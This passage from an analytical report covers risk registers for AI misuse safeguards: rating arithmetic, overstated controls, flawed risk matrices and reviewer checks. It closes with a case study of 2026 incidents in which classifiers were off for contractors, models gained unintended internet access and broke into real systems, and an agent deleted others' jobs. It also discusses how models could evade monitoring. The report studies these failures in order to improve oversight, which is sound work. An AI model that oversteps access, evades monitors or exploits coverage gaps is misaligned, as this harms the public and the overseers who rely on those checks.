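**Restricting access** to vetted customers lowers the expected risk more than a clean test does, and it limits the damage if the safeguards turn out to be weak, though it doesn't make a weakness less likely. The figures assume that vetted customers face the same classifiers as everyone else and that vetting keeps out the same share of every group of attackers. In practice, the most persistent attackers are also the most likely to get through vetting. METR's template includes a milder version, in which anyone can use the service but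 unverified users' requests for dangerous capabilities go to a weaker model.

A new safeguard is worth adding mainly if it is independent of the existing ones, meaning that it works when they fail. If it shares their weakness, it adds almost no protection. Before the developer buys one, the board should ask for it to be tested against attacks that have already beaten the existing safeguards.

**Delay.** A four-week delay avoids only about 0.08 expected events, so it achieves little unless the developer uses the time to test or repair something. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept work on Astra on hold until it could move the model to more secure systems. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It also held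 back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in August that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays. Such costs can create pressure to call the problem solved, which is a reason to set the conditions for ending a delay before it starts.

**Acceptance by a named owner.** Someone with the authority to change the limit can accept a risk above it. The register should then record that person's name, the reasons, the date the acceptance ends and the events that would end it sooner. A product manager can't sensibly accept, on the board's behalf, a risk of serious crimes against people outside the company. Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom, because they may proceed only if the risk meets the criteria they set in advance, even if an executive has accepted it.

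It should also be clear who is responsible when several groups take part. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and a board committee oversaw the leadership's decisions. If leaders reject the group's advice, the register should record the advice and the leaders' reasons for rejecting it.

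In the example, the developer's strongest choice is to start with vetted customers and commission another test. If the test is clean, the expected risk falls to about 0.13 events a year, which is acceptable under all three decision rules. The developer can then consider wider access with better evidence than it has now.

### Do cautious ratings turn every entry red?

Many risk registers show unacceptable risks in red. Critics of cautious rating could fairly object that evidence about AI safeguards is weak almost everywhere, so a company that rates every risk by its upper bound will mark most of them red. The board then can't see which risks to deal with first, and staff learn to treat red ratings as normal.

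The three entries below show the problem. Each has a limit of 0.5 events a year, and each exceeds it at the upper bound.

| Entry | Mean | 95% upper bound | Rating by mean | Confidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1.1 | 5 | Above limit | Low | Restrict access and test |
| Service for vetted customers | 0.27 | 1.25 | Within limit, but not the safety margin | Low | Test before expanding |
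| Older model with a known gap | 0.9 | 1.1 | Above limit | High | Repair or withdraw |

Reporting the rating and the confidence separately makes the differences visible again. The older model needs a repair, and another test would waste time because the developer already knows what it would show. The service for vetted customers mostly needs better evidence. The service would look slightly worse than the older model if they were compared only by upper bound, even though its expected risk is less than a third as high.

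Confidence should be defined in terms of the decision. Here, it is high if all the plausible values of the residual risk are on the same side of the limit, and low if they fall on both sides. A risk that could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 events a year is very uncertain, but if the limit is outside that range, a more precise estimate within it wouldn't change the decision, so the developer can spend its testing budget elsewhere.

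When the rating and the confidence in it are reported separately, a hurried reader may shorten "within limit, low confidence" to "within limit". Low confidence should therefore have automatic consequences, such as an earlier expiry date and a ban on wider release until new evidence arrives. Otherwise, the team responsible for the safeguard has little reason to improve its evidence, and nobody acts on the doubts recorded in the confidence column.

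## How safeguard ratings come to be overstated, and how a reviewer can tell

The first register entry in the running example gave a residual risk of 0.1 events a year, and a more careful calculation gave about 1. The team made this tenfold error by crediting the safeguards with an effectiveness it had never measured, which didn't require anyone to lie. The result let the launch go ahead, so nobody else had much reason to question it.

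### How often ratings prove too high

Some of the best evidence comes from accounting, because companies publish ratings of their controls and sometimes have to correct their accounts later. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting work. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that restated their accounts and had control weaknesses when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of them had reported a weakness during that period. Most had reported that their controls were effective, and so had their auditors. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time.

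The figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of good ratings are wrong. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so the 32.4% shows how often a report reveals a weakness that exists. To decide how far to trust a good rating, a reviewer also needs to know how common weaknesses are. In the running example, the chance of a serious weakness is 20%. Suppose the team's self-assessment would reveal a weakness 32.4% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it reports no weakness, the chance that there is one anyway is:

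(0.2 × 0.676) ÷ (0.2 × 0.676 + 0.8) ≈ 0.14

The clean self-assessment lowers the chance from 20% to about 14%, compared with about 5% after a clean outside test. The expected risk would still be about 0.8 events a year, above the board's limit of 0.5.

The accounting figure may not carry over to AI. Rice and Weber caution that it may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. But the direct evidence on AI safeguards is no more reassuring. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero.

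### Six ways to overstate a safeguard

| How it happens | Sign in the register | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor counts a safeguard's existence as effectiveness | "Strong" beside a product name or a launch date | Ask for a test result, and give no credit without one |
| Testers examine one component, but the rating covers the whole system | A test report that names a classifier but no sales channel | Run attacks that beat one component against the complete service |
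| Fixed tests stand in for adaptive attackers | Scores that rise with every release on an unchanged test set | Compare them with results on attacks the developer hasn't seen |
| The people responsible for a safeguard rate it | The same name under "owner" and "assessor" | Get another rating from someone who hasn't seen the original |
| One safeguard lowers both the inherent and the residual rating | A capability test with refusals or filters switched on | List what testers switched off, and credit only those safeguards |
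| A low residual rating draws testing elsewhere | A large gap between the two ratings beside an old test date | Sort the register by the size of the gap |

The effectiveness of safeguards is hard to measure, so a long list of them can pass for strong protection. Monitoring is especially easy to overrate. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible faults, because a better score for detecting a fault can greatly reduce the overall rating even though the hazard is as large as before. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it lowers its risk rating because of alarms that reach its staff only after an attacker has the answers.

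When testers examine each component alone, someone has to combine the results, and how they do so can affect the rating more than the tests themselves. The risk company Protecht gives the example of two controls that reduce likelihood by 60% and 30%. If they stop entirely different events, the total reduction is 90%. If the stronger control already stops everything the weaker one would, the total is 60%. In between, the weaker control might stop 30% of whatever gets past the stronger one, for a total of 72%. In the running example, the same component tests could therefore imply 1, 4 or 2.8 events a year. Only a test of the complete service can show which figure is closest.

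A fixed test set becomes easier as the developer trains against it. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of the attacks in an old set but only 40 of 50 new ones written by outsiders. Because the new sample is small, the true rate for attacks of that kind could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, but even 89% is far below 99%. The gap between the two scores shows how much the developer's score depends on attacks it already knew about, though neither score measures effectiveness directly.

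The people who run a safeguard often know it best, so it makes sense for them to rate it first. The Basel Committee expects a bank's business units to set up their own controls, assess how well those controls work and report the remaining risk. Somebody else then has to challenge their assessment. The Committee's 2014 *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* therefore lists as one criterion a process for using audit findings to challenge self-assessments.

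Incentives affect what people report. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed their auditor or management, which is a good reason to ask someone new to rate a safeguard.

Honest reporting can also lead to penalties. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) describes a later study, by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, of 659 companies that restated their accounts. Only 134 of them had reported control weaknesses beforehand. According to the American Accounting Association, those companies were more likely to face penalties than the ones that had reported none. An AI developer would likewise discourage honest reporting if it punished a team for finding a weakness in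 its own classifier but not a team that never looked.

A simpler error is to count a safeguard in both the inherent and residual ratings. This happens when testers leave the safeguard on while they measure the baseline. In the running example, if refusal training alone would halve the risk, this mistake would also halve the residual figure, from 1 event a year to the board's limit of 0.5. An inherent rating that falls soon after the company adds a safeguard is a sign of this error.

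The last row of the table describes a planning mistake that makes the other five harder to find. Fieldguide, a supplier of audit software, says auditors typically test controls more deeply where inherent risk is high and residual risk is low, because the controls there are what keep the risk low. A manager who assigns tests by residual risk does the opposite. Suppose the developer has a second service with an inherent risk of 0.6 events a year and a residual risk of 0.3, while the public service is still rated at 0.1. The second service gets three-quarters of the testing budget if the manager divides it in proportion to residual risk, but only about 3% if the manager divides it by how much risk the safeguards supposedly remove. Under the first plan, the public service keeps its low rating partly because few people are looking for evidence against it.

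### Arithmetic on a five-point scale

The scale can also make a rating wrong. Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so the worst risks score 25. If an assessor judges the safeguards 80% effective and cuts a score of 25 by 80%, the result is 5, which a typical register would label "low".

Protecht calls applying percentage reductions to such scores the "standard" method in its software, but advises users to treat the result only as a guide. The method works for real quantities, such as dollars or events per year, but a score of 5 is only a label for a class, and the classes often cover very different ranges.

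Suppose each likelihood step stands for a tenfold change in frequency. An 80% cut divides the frequency by 5. Since log₁₀(5) is about 0.7, the likelihood rating falls by about 0.7 of a step, from 5 to 4.3. The impact rating stays at 5 because each crime that still happens does as much harm as before. With ratings of 4.3 and 5, the risk is still near the top corner of the grid.

| Effectiveness | 25 cut by that percentage | Likelihood on the tenfold scale | Likelihood × impact of 5 |
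|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 3 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 0.025 | 2 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.0025 | 1 | 5 |

The safeguards would have to be 99.99% effective to bring the score down to 5 on this scale. At 99%, the percentage method gives a score of 0.25, although the lowest possible score is 1.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a scale of this type. Its five likelihood classes are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The boundaries are a factor of five apart, so an 80% cut in likelihood moves a risk down by one class. For example, a likelihood of 20% falls to 4%, which moves the risk from class 4 to class 3. Cutting the class number, 4, by 80% would instead give 0.8, which is below the bottom of the scale.

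A risk can also drop a class with almost no change in likelihood. If the boundary between two classes is 5%, revising an estimate from 5.1% to 4.9% lowers the rating by one class, so reviewers should look closely at estimates just below a boundary.

The labels on risk matrices contribute to the confusion. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that the axes almost always represent nonlinear scales, even when the labels run evenly from 1 to 5. In online experiments with 2,699 people in total, they found that labels increasing by a constant factor, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people understand the grid.

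Krisper raises the more basic objection that multiplying two ranks has no defined meaning, because a ranking scale shows which of two items is higher but not by how much. The product can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, if each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, a risk with likelihood 5 and impact 1 has ten times the expected harm of one with likelihood 3 and impact 2, but the larger risk scores 5 and the smaller one scores 6.

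Subtracting scores has similar problems. In Fieldguide's example, a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5 add up to an inherent score of 8, and subtracting a control rating of 4 leaves a residual score of 4. With the same control rating, a risk with an inherent score of 4 would have no residual risk.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices have mathematical limits even when used carefully. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, but a US military standard would rate the first "medium"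 and the second "high".

Cox found that the rankings can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A register of AI misuse may well have that pattern, with many minor abuses and a few potential disasters.

Krisper would replace the grids with numerical estimates. Cox recommends using the grids with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. That is enough if the grid is only for display, because the assessor can calculate the residual risk in events a year and then find the matching class. In the running example, the claimed fall from 10 events a year to 0.1 is two tenfold steps, while the fall to about 1 is one step.

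### Who checks the ratings

Internal auditors work for a company but are independent of the teams they examine, so they are well placed to find these errors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of oversight in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

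They found internal audit "almost entirely absent". Seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0%. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%, because its policy mentions independent internal audit. But the policy doesn't make clear whether the auditors would review AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed procedure.

| Developer | Internal audit | External audit or review | Outside replication of safeguard tests |
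|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 25% |

External review was more common, but much of it would not test whether a safeguard works. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its own policy. Anthropic planned outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer that followed its own procedures could pass either review with a classifier that is easy to defeat. OpenAI came closer to what a risk register needs by committing to outside stress tests of its safeguards, but it did not commit to audits of its risk assessments. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports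 without interference.

These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than its policy promises. A 0% for internal audit means the policy doesn't mention it, so the developer could still have auditors who examine its safeguards. The scores also predate the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which had the third-highest overall score. Despite these limitations, the results give outsiders little reason to assume that an independent person has checked a published rating.

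### A reviewer's procedure

A board member, regulator or major customer can do much of the checking without a laboratory. The quickest check is to find the safeguard whose loss would raise the risk most, set its effectiveness to zero, and recalculate the residual risk. The reviewer also has to remove credit for anything that depends on that safeguard. For example, if the safeguard is a set of classifiers, account bans that rely on them to flag users should get no credit either.

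In the current register entry, the risk rises from about 1 event a year to about 9 without the classifiers, so the review should concentrate on the evidence for them. If the risk had stayed below 0.5 events a year without them, an error in their rating couldn't change the decision, and the reviewer could spend the time elsewhere.

The reviewer next traces each claim about a safeguard to a dated test on each channel through which the model is offered. A safeguard gets no credit on a channel where it hasn't been tested, just as auditors give no credit for untested controls. If the developer in the example also sells its model through a cloud reseller, and the outside testers never examined that route, its safeguards get no credit there.

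| Channel | Share of attempts | Latest test | *q* | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 60% | November 2, 2026 | 0.108 | 0.65 |
| Programming interface | 30% | November 2, 2026 | 0.108 | 0.32 |
| Cloud reseller | 10% | None | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.197 | 1.97 |

The reseller handles a tenth of the attempts but accounts for half the estimated risk, and the estimated total is nearly twice the figure in the register. Testing the reseller channel could quickly lower that estimate, but it could also reveal a gap like the one Anthropic disclosed in its classifiers in 2026.

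A reviewer can then compare past ratings with incidents by applying Rice and Weber's method within a single company. The reviewer starts with incidents in which a safeguard failed and looks up how the company rated that safeguard the day before. If most of the failed safeguards were rated "strong", the ratings give little warning.

The reviewer can also add up the expected events across many ratings and compare the total with the number that occurred. A single row rated at 0.1 events a year is almost impossible to check, but 20 such rows over three years give an expected total of 6. If 14 events occurred, the ratings were probably too low, because independent events with an average of 6 would reach 14 less than 1% of the time. A count well below 6 is less informative, since the company may have missed some incidents. For severe harms with no history, the reviewer can use lesser failures,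 such as confirmed jailbreaks or hours when a classifier was offline.

The most expensive check is to have an independent tester repeat the test that the rating depends on most, which in the example is the attack on the complete service. The new tester needs the same configuration and a description of the method, but shouldn't see the original results. If the original team had no successes in 300 attempts and the new tester has 9 in 300, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The configuration may have changed, or the original team may have been less skilled or less careful in scoring answers. The new tester should also get some extra time to change the attacks, because an exact repeat can miss the same weaknesses as the original test.

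Expert discussion can supplement these checks. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the ratings in the UK government's national risk register, partly to avoid groupthink. Panels are useful for judging questions such as how many people would attempt a crime, but much less useful for judging whether a classifier works, because testers can find that out by attacking it.

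### When reviewers overcorrect

Reviewers also have incentives, which can lead them to add caution at every step. They may be blamed after an incident if they approved a weak safeguard, but they will seldom hear again about a sound one they marked down.

Suppose a reviewer doubles the inherent risk in the example to 20 events a year because the number of attackers is uncertain, and lowers effectiveness from 89% to 50% because the team rated its own work. The reviewer then compares the result with half the board's limit to leave a safety margin. The estimated risk is now 10 events a year, which is 40 times the reduced limit of 0.25, while the best estimate was about twice the board's actual limit. The reviewer could defend each adjustment separately, but making all three means assuming that nearly everything is as bad as it could be.

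A company that acts on such a figure may withdraw a useful service, or tighten a classifier until it blocks legitimate researchers, when the safeguard only needed another test. Teams may also stop reporting weaknesses if the reviewer marks them down more for doing so than for having no evidence.

The zero-effectiveness check is easy to misuse in this way. It shows how much depends on the classifiers, but it doesn't estimate the residual risk. If testers have attacked the complete service and found it strong, entering 9 events a year would be almost as far, proportionally, from the best estimate of 1 as the team's original 0.1 was.

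Reviewers should also look for errors that make a safeguard seem less effective than it is, and be willing to raise its rating when they find them. Testing one component alone can understate the overall protection, for example when a classifier misses a request that the model then refuses. An automated grader may also count useless answers as successful attacks.

Reviewers can best avoid overcorrecting by tying each change to a specific fault. The reviewer names the fault, corrects it, recalculates, and adds general caution only once, in the safety margin. Someone should also compare the reviewer's past judgments with later test results. If a reviewer said that 20 safeguards were weak and later tests found 16 of them working as claimed, the reviewer was too harsh. The same results would not show that the reviewer was too harsh if the reviewer had withheld credit only because the safeguards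 were untested, and the company could now restore credit for the 16 that worked.

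## A published case: Anthropic's revised risk ratings of 2026

Outsiders can seldom compare a company's risk rating with what the company later learned about its safeguards, but Anthropic made this possible in 2026. In February, it rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August, it disclosed that the classifiers this rating relied on had failed to screen the traffic of about 50,000 people for eleven months, and it raised the February rating to "low".

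### The argument in February

Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks in its February report.

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research and speed it up dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

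The rating for known weapons depended most on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic first assessed what a model could do without them. In its main experiment, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who used a Claude model without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Every participant still made critical errors. The score with Claude was about 2.5 times the score with only the internet, slightly below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. But given the margin of error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, a range that includes the threshold.

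Anthropic had run this experiment on Claude Opus 4, which was older than Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It protected both models with ASL-3 safeguards anyway. It also said it was hard to translate test scores into how much a model would help someone on a real project lasting months.

Anthropic then assumed that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that keep the model's answers accurate. It acknowledged that a person might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and said it was less confident in the safeguards in that case.

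Anthropic gave refusal training little credit because widely known jailbreaks could defeat it in most current models. Nearly all the protection against ordinary users therefore came from classifiers. To find weaknesses in the classifiers, Anthropic paid outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month took part on average. It also hired firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. It had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, though it had been slower than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.

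In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If the classifiers stopped nothing on those days and let through 1% of the risk on the others, they would be roughly 80% to 90% effective. Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make answers somewhat worse, which would raise these figures. Even so, a "very low" rating must also have depended on how few people attempt such attacks.

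Two details of the February report became important later. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if its classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, it would treat this as similar to, but worse than, a period with a public universal jailbreak. It expected such events to be rare. The report also described how Anthropic checked coverage: it periodically listed its deployed models across channels, and it sent identical test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each.

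### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's August report covers events up to July 15, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers, and the company uses the results to improve the models. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

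The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so none of the traffic reached any system that might have reviewed it. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less demanding class of attacker in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of them.

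This was a failure of coverage rather than of design or operation. Red teaming the public service would not have revealed it, because nobody had to defeat the classifiers. By the standard of the February footnote, the contractors had something worse than a universal jailbreak throughout the period.

The gap was also large compared with the exceptions Anthropic had knowingly made. In February, Anthropic reported that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without classifiers and that a few hundred other users had exemptions. (Government staff with security clearances used a separate product.) About five times as many contractors had access without classifiers that no one had approved.

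In the running example, if 5% of the serious attackers had found work on such a platform, that channel alone would use up the board's limit of 0.5 events a year.

### What the transcripts showed

Anthropic then looked for misuse it had missed. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts.

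They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning fits its assumption that an attacker needs weeks of help, but it is weaker if one good session is enough.

The sample of 30 is the weakest part of the evidence. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 35 concerning ones among the 378. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have got a job in red teaming, where harmful questions would have attracted the least attention. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken a few people a few days.

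The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. It read the human side of the conversations, so it could have overlooked someone who asked innocent-looking questions and combined the answers afterwards. In February, Anthropic had listed that tactic as a possible threat. A reviewer could measure the miss rate by planting known harmful conversations in the data, including some of this kind, and counting how many the model flags. The search is currently good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker.

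Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Closing the gap brings *q* on the channel back down from 1, but the risk register should still show a higher estimated chance of other failures, because the assessor has just found one that went unnoticed. If the chance of a serious weakness in the running example went from 20% to 30%, the expected risk would rise from about 1.1 to 1.6 events a year, even with the known gap closed.

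Anthropic also revisited its first report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, and raised the rating for February from "very low" to "low". It did so even though no harm had been detected, because about 50,000 people had been able to use the models without the classifiers' protection.

### The access key

In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip about a separate incident on the same platforms and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to run models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers.

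The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who follows AI, adds that the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger agreed that use for biological weapons was unlikely and worried more that someone might have used the answers to train a rival model.

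The route had been open for several weeks, so the 90-minute response was a tiny share of the exposure. If it was open for three weeks, an instant response would have shortened the exposure by about 0.3%, while noticing the misuse a week earlier would have shortened it by a third. In February, Anthropic had considered that an attacker might steal a key from an approved customer, and it had vendors watching for leaked keys. But the contractors in this case weren't customers with exemptions, and an outsider gave the warning.

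### Why the misalignment rating also rose

In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the category it had called sabotage in February, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its models had gained unintended internet access during tests and, in three cases, had broken into real systems. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

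Anthropic changed the two ratings for different reasons. It changed the weapons rating because it learned that a safeguard had been missing. It raised the misalignment rating because it had become less sure of its own reasoning, although it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior staff disagreed about this increase. If a register showed only the two new ratings, readers couldn't tell which risk needed a repair and which needed better evidence.

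The misalignment argument is the more mathematical of the two. Anthropic first sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and harm that arrives by some route other than eight it has listed, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It divides the rest into three types and factors each one:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

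The last factor is the same as *q*, and the first two together make up the inherent risk. Anthropic makes a claim about each type in words, without putting numbers on the factors.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence or harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive (appears across a wide range of inputs) | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
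| Unknown and context-dependent (appears only in conditions that tests could miss) | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of these claims depend on the models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If they had such capabilities, a clean test result would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

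thezvi has no quarrel with the formula, which is true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The blogger's best objection is that the factors aren't independent. If a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, it has already escaped detection, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated the harm. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 1% and half the harm would get through. The expected harm is then 0.5% of the full amount. If models can hide what they are doing, the two factors might be 10% and 90%, and the expected harm would be 9%, or 18 times as much. This is a common-cause failure, and an assessor can allow for it only by estimating both factors together.

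The evidence on mitigation is mixed. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to make several attempts to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one. The blogger replied that the company had failed to notice its models attacking real websites. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also covers only a sample of some kinds of traffic. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. An assessor can start to estimate *q* from these measurements, which don't suggest a value close to zero.

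A different criticism of the list of eight routes to harm was that preparing for eight known dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle a ninth. The blogger also found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and noted that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". The total risk includes that one, so it can't be lower than "low" if the word means the same in both ratings. The blogger accepted that a catastrophe soon was unlikely but leaned towards "medium". Without a scale that ties the words to probabilities, neither Anthropic nor the blogger can show that the other is wrong.

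Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to check the draft against internal documents and messages. The model disclosed its conflict of interest, described the misalignment section as largely faithful, and criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The check took 24 minutes. It can catch a draft that contradicts the company's records, but it would probably miss a gap that nobody has recorded.

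### METR's review of the research section

METR reviewed a different part of the February report, the section on risks from automated research. Anthropic rated these risks "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to replace its researchers. The section gave little weight to safeguards, so the rating was close to an inherent one and its reliability depended mainly on the evidence about the model's capabilities.

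METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. The original, which METR recommends to readers, assesses the section as METR first received it. The updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared an internal review of its report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and details of a staff survey. METR also considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers of the public report had none of this information, so they had less reason to believe the rating than METR or Anthropic did.

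Later in the year, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A reviewer can consistently hold both positions if it has its own reasons to believe that a risk is low but finds that the company's argument doesn't establish it. In a risk register, such a finding should lower the grade of evidence but need not change the estimate.

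The threshold had been unclear. In the February version of its policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. The difference is large, because researchers could double their output without doubling the pace of progress if they were also waiting for computing power. Until Anthropic specified the first meaning in April, nobody could check a claim to be well below the threshold.

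By August, Anthropic rated this risk "low", with less confidence than before. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models. On a newer test, in which models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, its best internal model succeeded 62.8% of the time. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

### Credit and blame

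Anthropic found the classifier gap, published it and corrected an old rating that few outsiders would have questioned. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have similar gaps that they haven't found or haven't reported, so the disclosure isn't a good reason to trust Anthropic less than them. Anthropic said it published its failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own safeguards.

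But Anthropic published the first rating when the gap was already about nine months old, and the gap stayed open for roughly two more months. The February report is more than 100 pages long and describes a vetting process, a bounty programme, dark-web searches and tests across cloud platforms. This detail made the assessment look more complete than it was. Readers could check each listed safeguard but had no way to see that a channel was missing from the list.

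The August report describes other similar failures. An employee whose use of AI wasn't monitored asked an agent to start other agents on sensitive computers, and these ran without monitoring too. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. In each case a safeguard existed and someone believed it was running. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that by October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its weapons safeguards could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended". Most of the previous year's events involved safeguards that failed to operate as intended.

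On balance, the case is a reason to trust that Anthropic is willing to correct a rating, and to doubt any developer's rating that relies on its own list of channels. The size of the correction is harder to judge, because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

### Checks that would have found the gap sooner

None of the checks below needs a laboratory or a skilled attacker.

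| Check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Compare the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers screened | About 400,000 missing exchanges a day, on average |
| Send a known harmful test request from a contractor's account | An unscreened request, on the first day |
| List every setting that can switch off a classifier, and who uses it | Outside contractors using a flag meant for internal work |
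| Count the people who can use the models without classifiers, and compare the total with approved exemptions | About 50,000 people whom nobody had approved |

Anthropic already ran a version of the second check on three platforms, so adding a fourth would have taken very little work, but someone had to remember that the feedback platforms existed. The reviewer's procedure of tracing each claim to a dated test on every channel has the same weakness, because a reviewer who starts from the company's list will miss whatever the company has left out. Comparing the two totals avoids this problem because missing traffic shows up as a difference between them, even if nobody knows where the traffic comes from.

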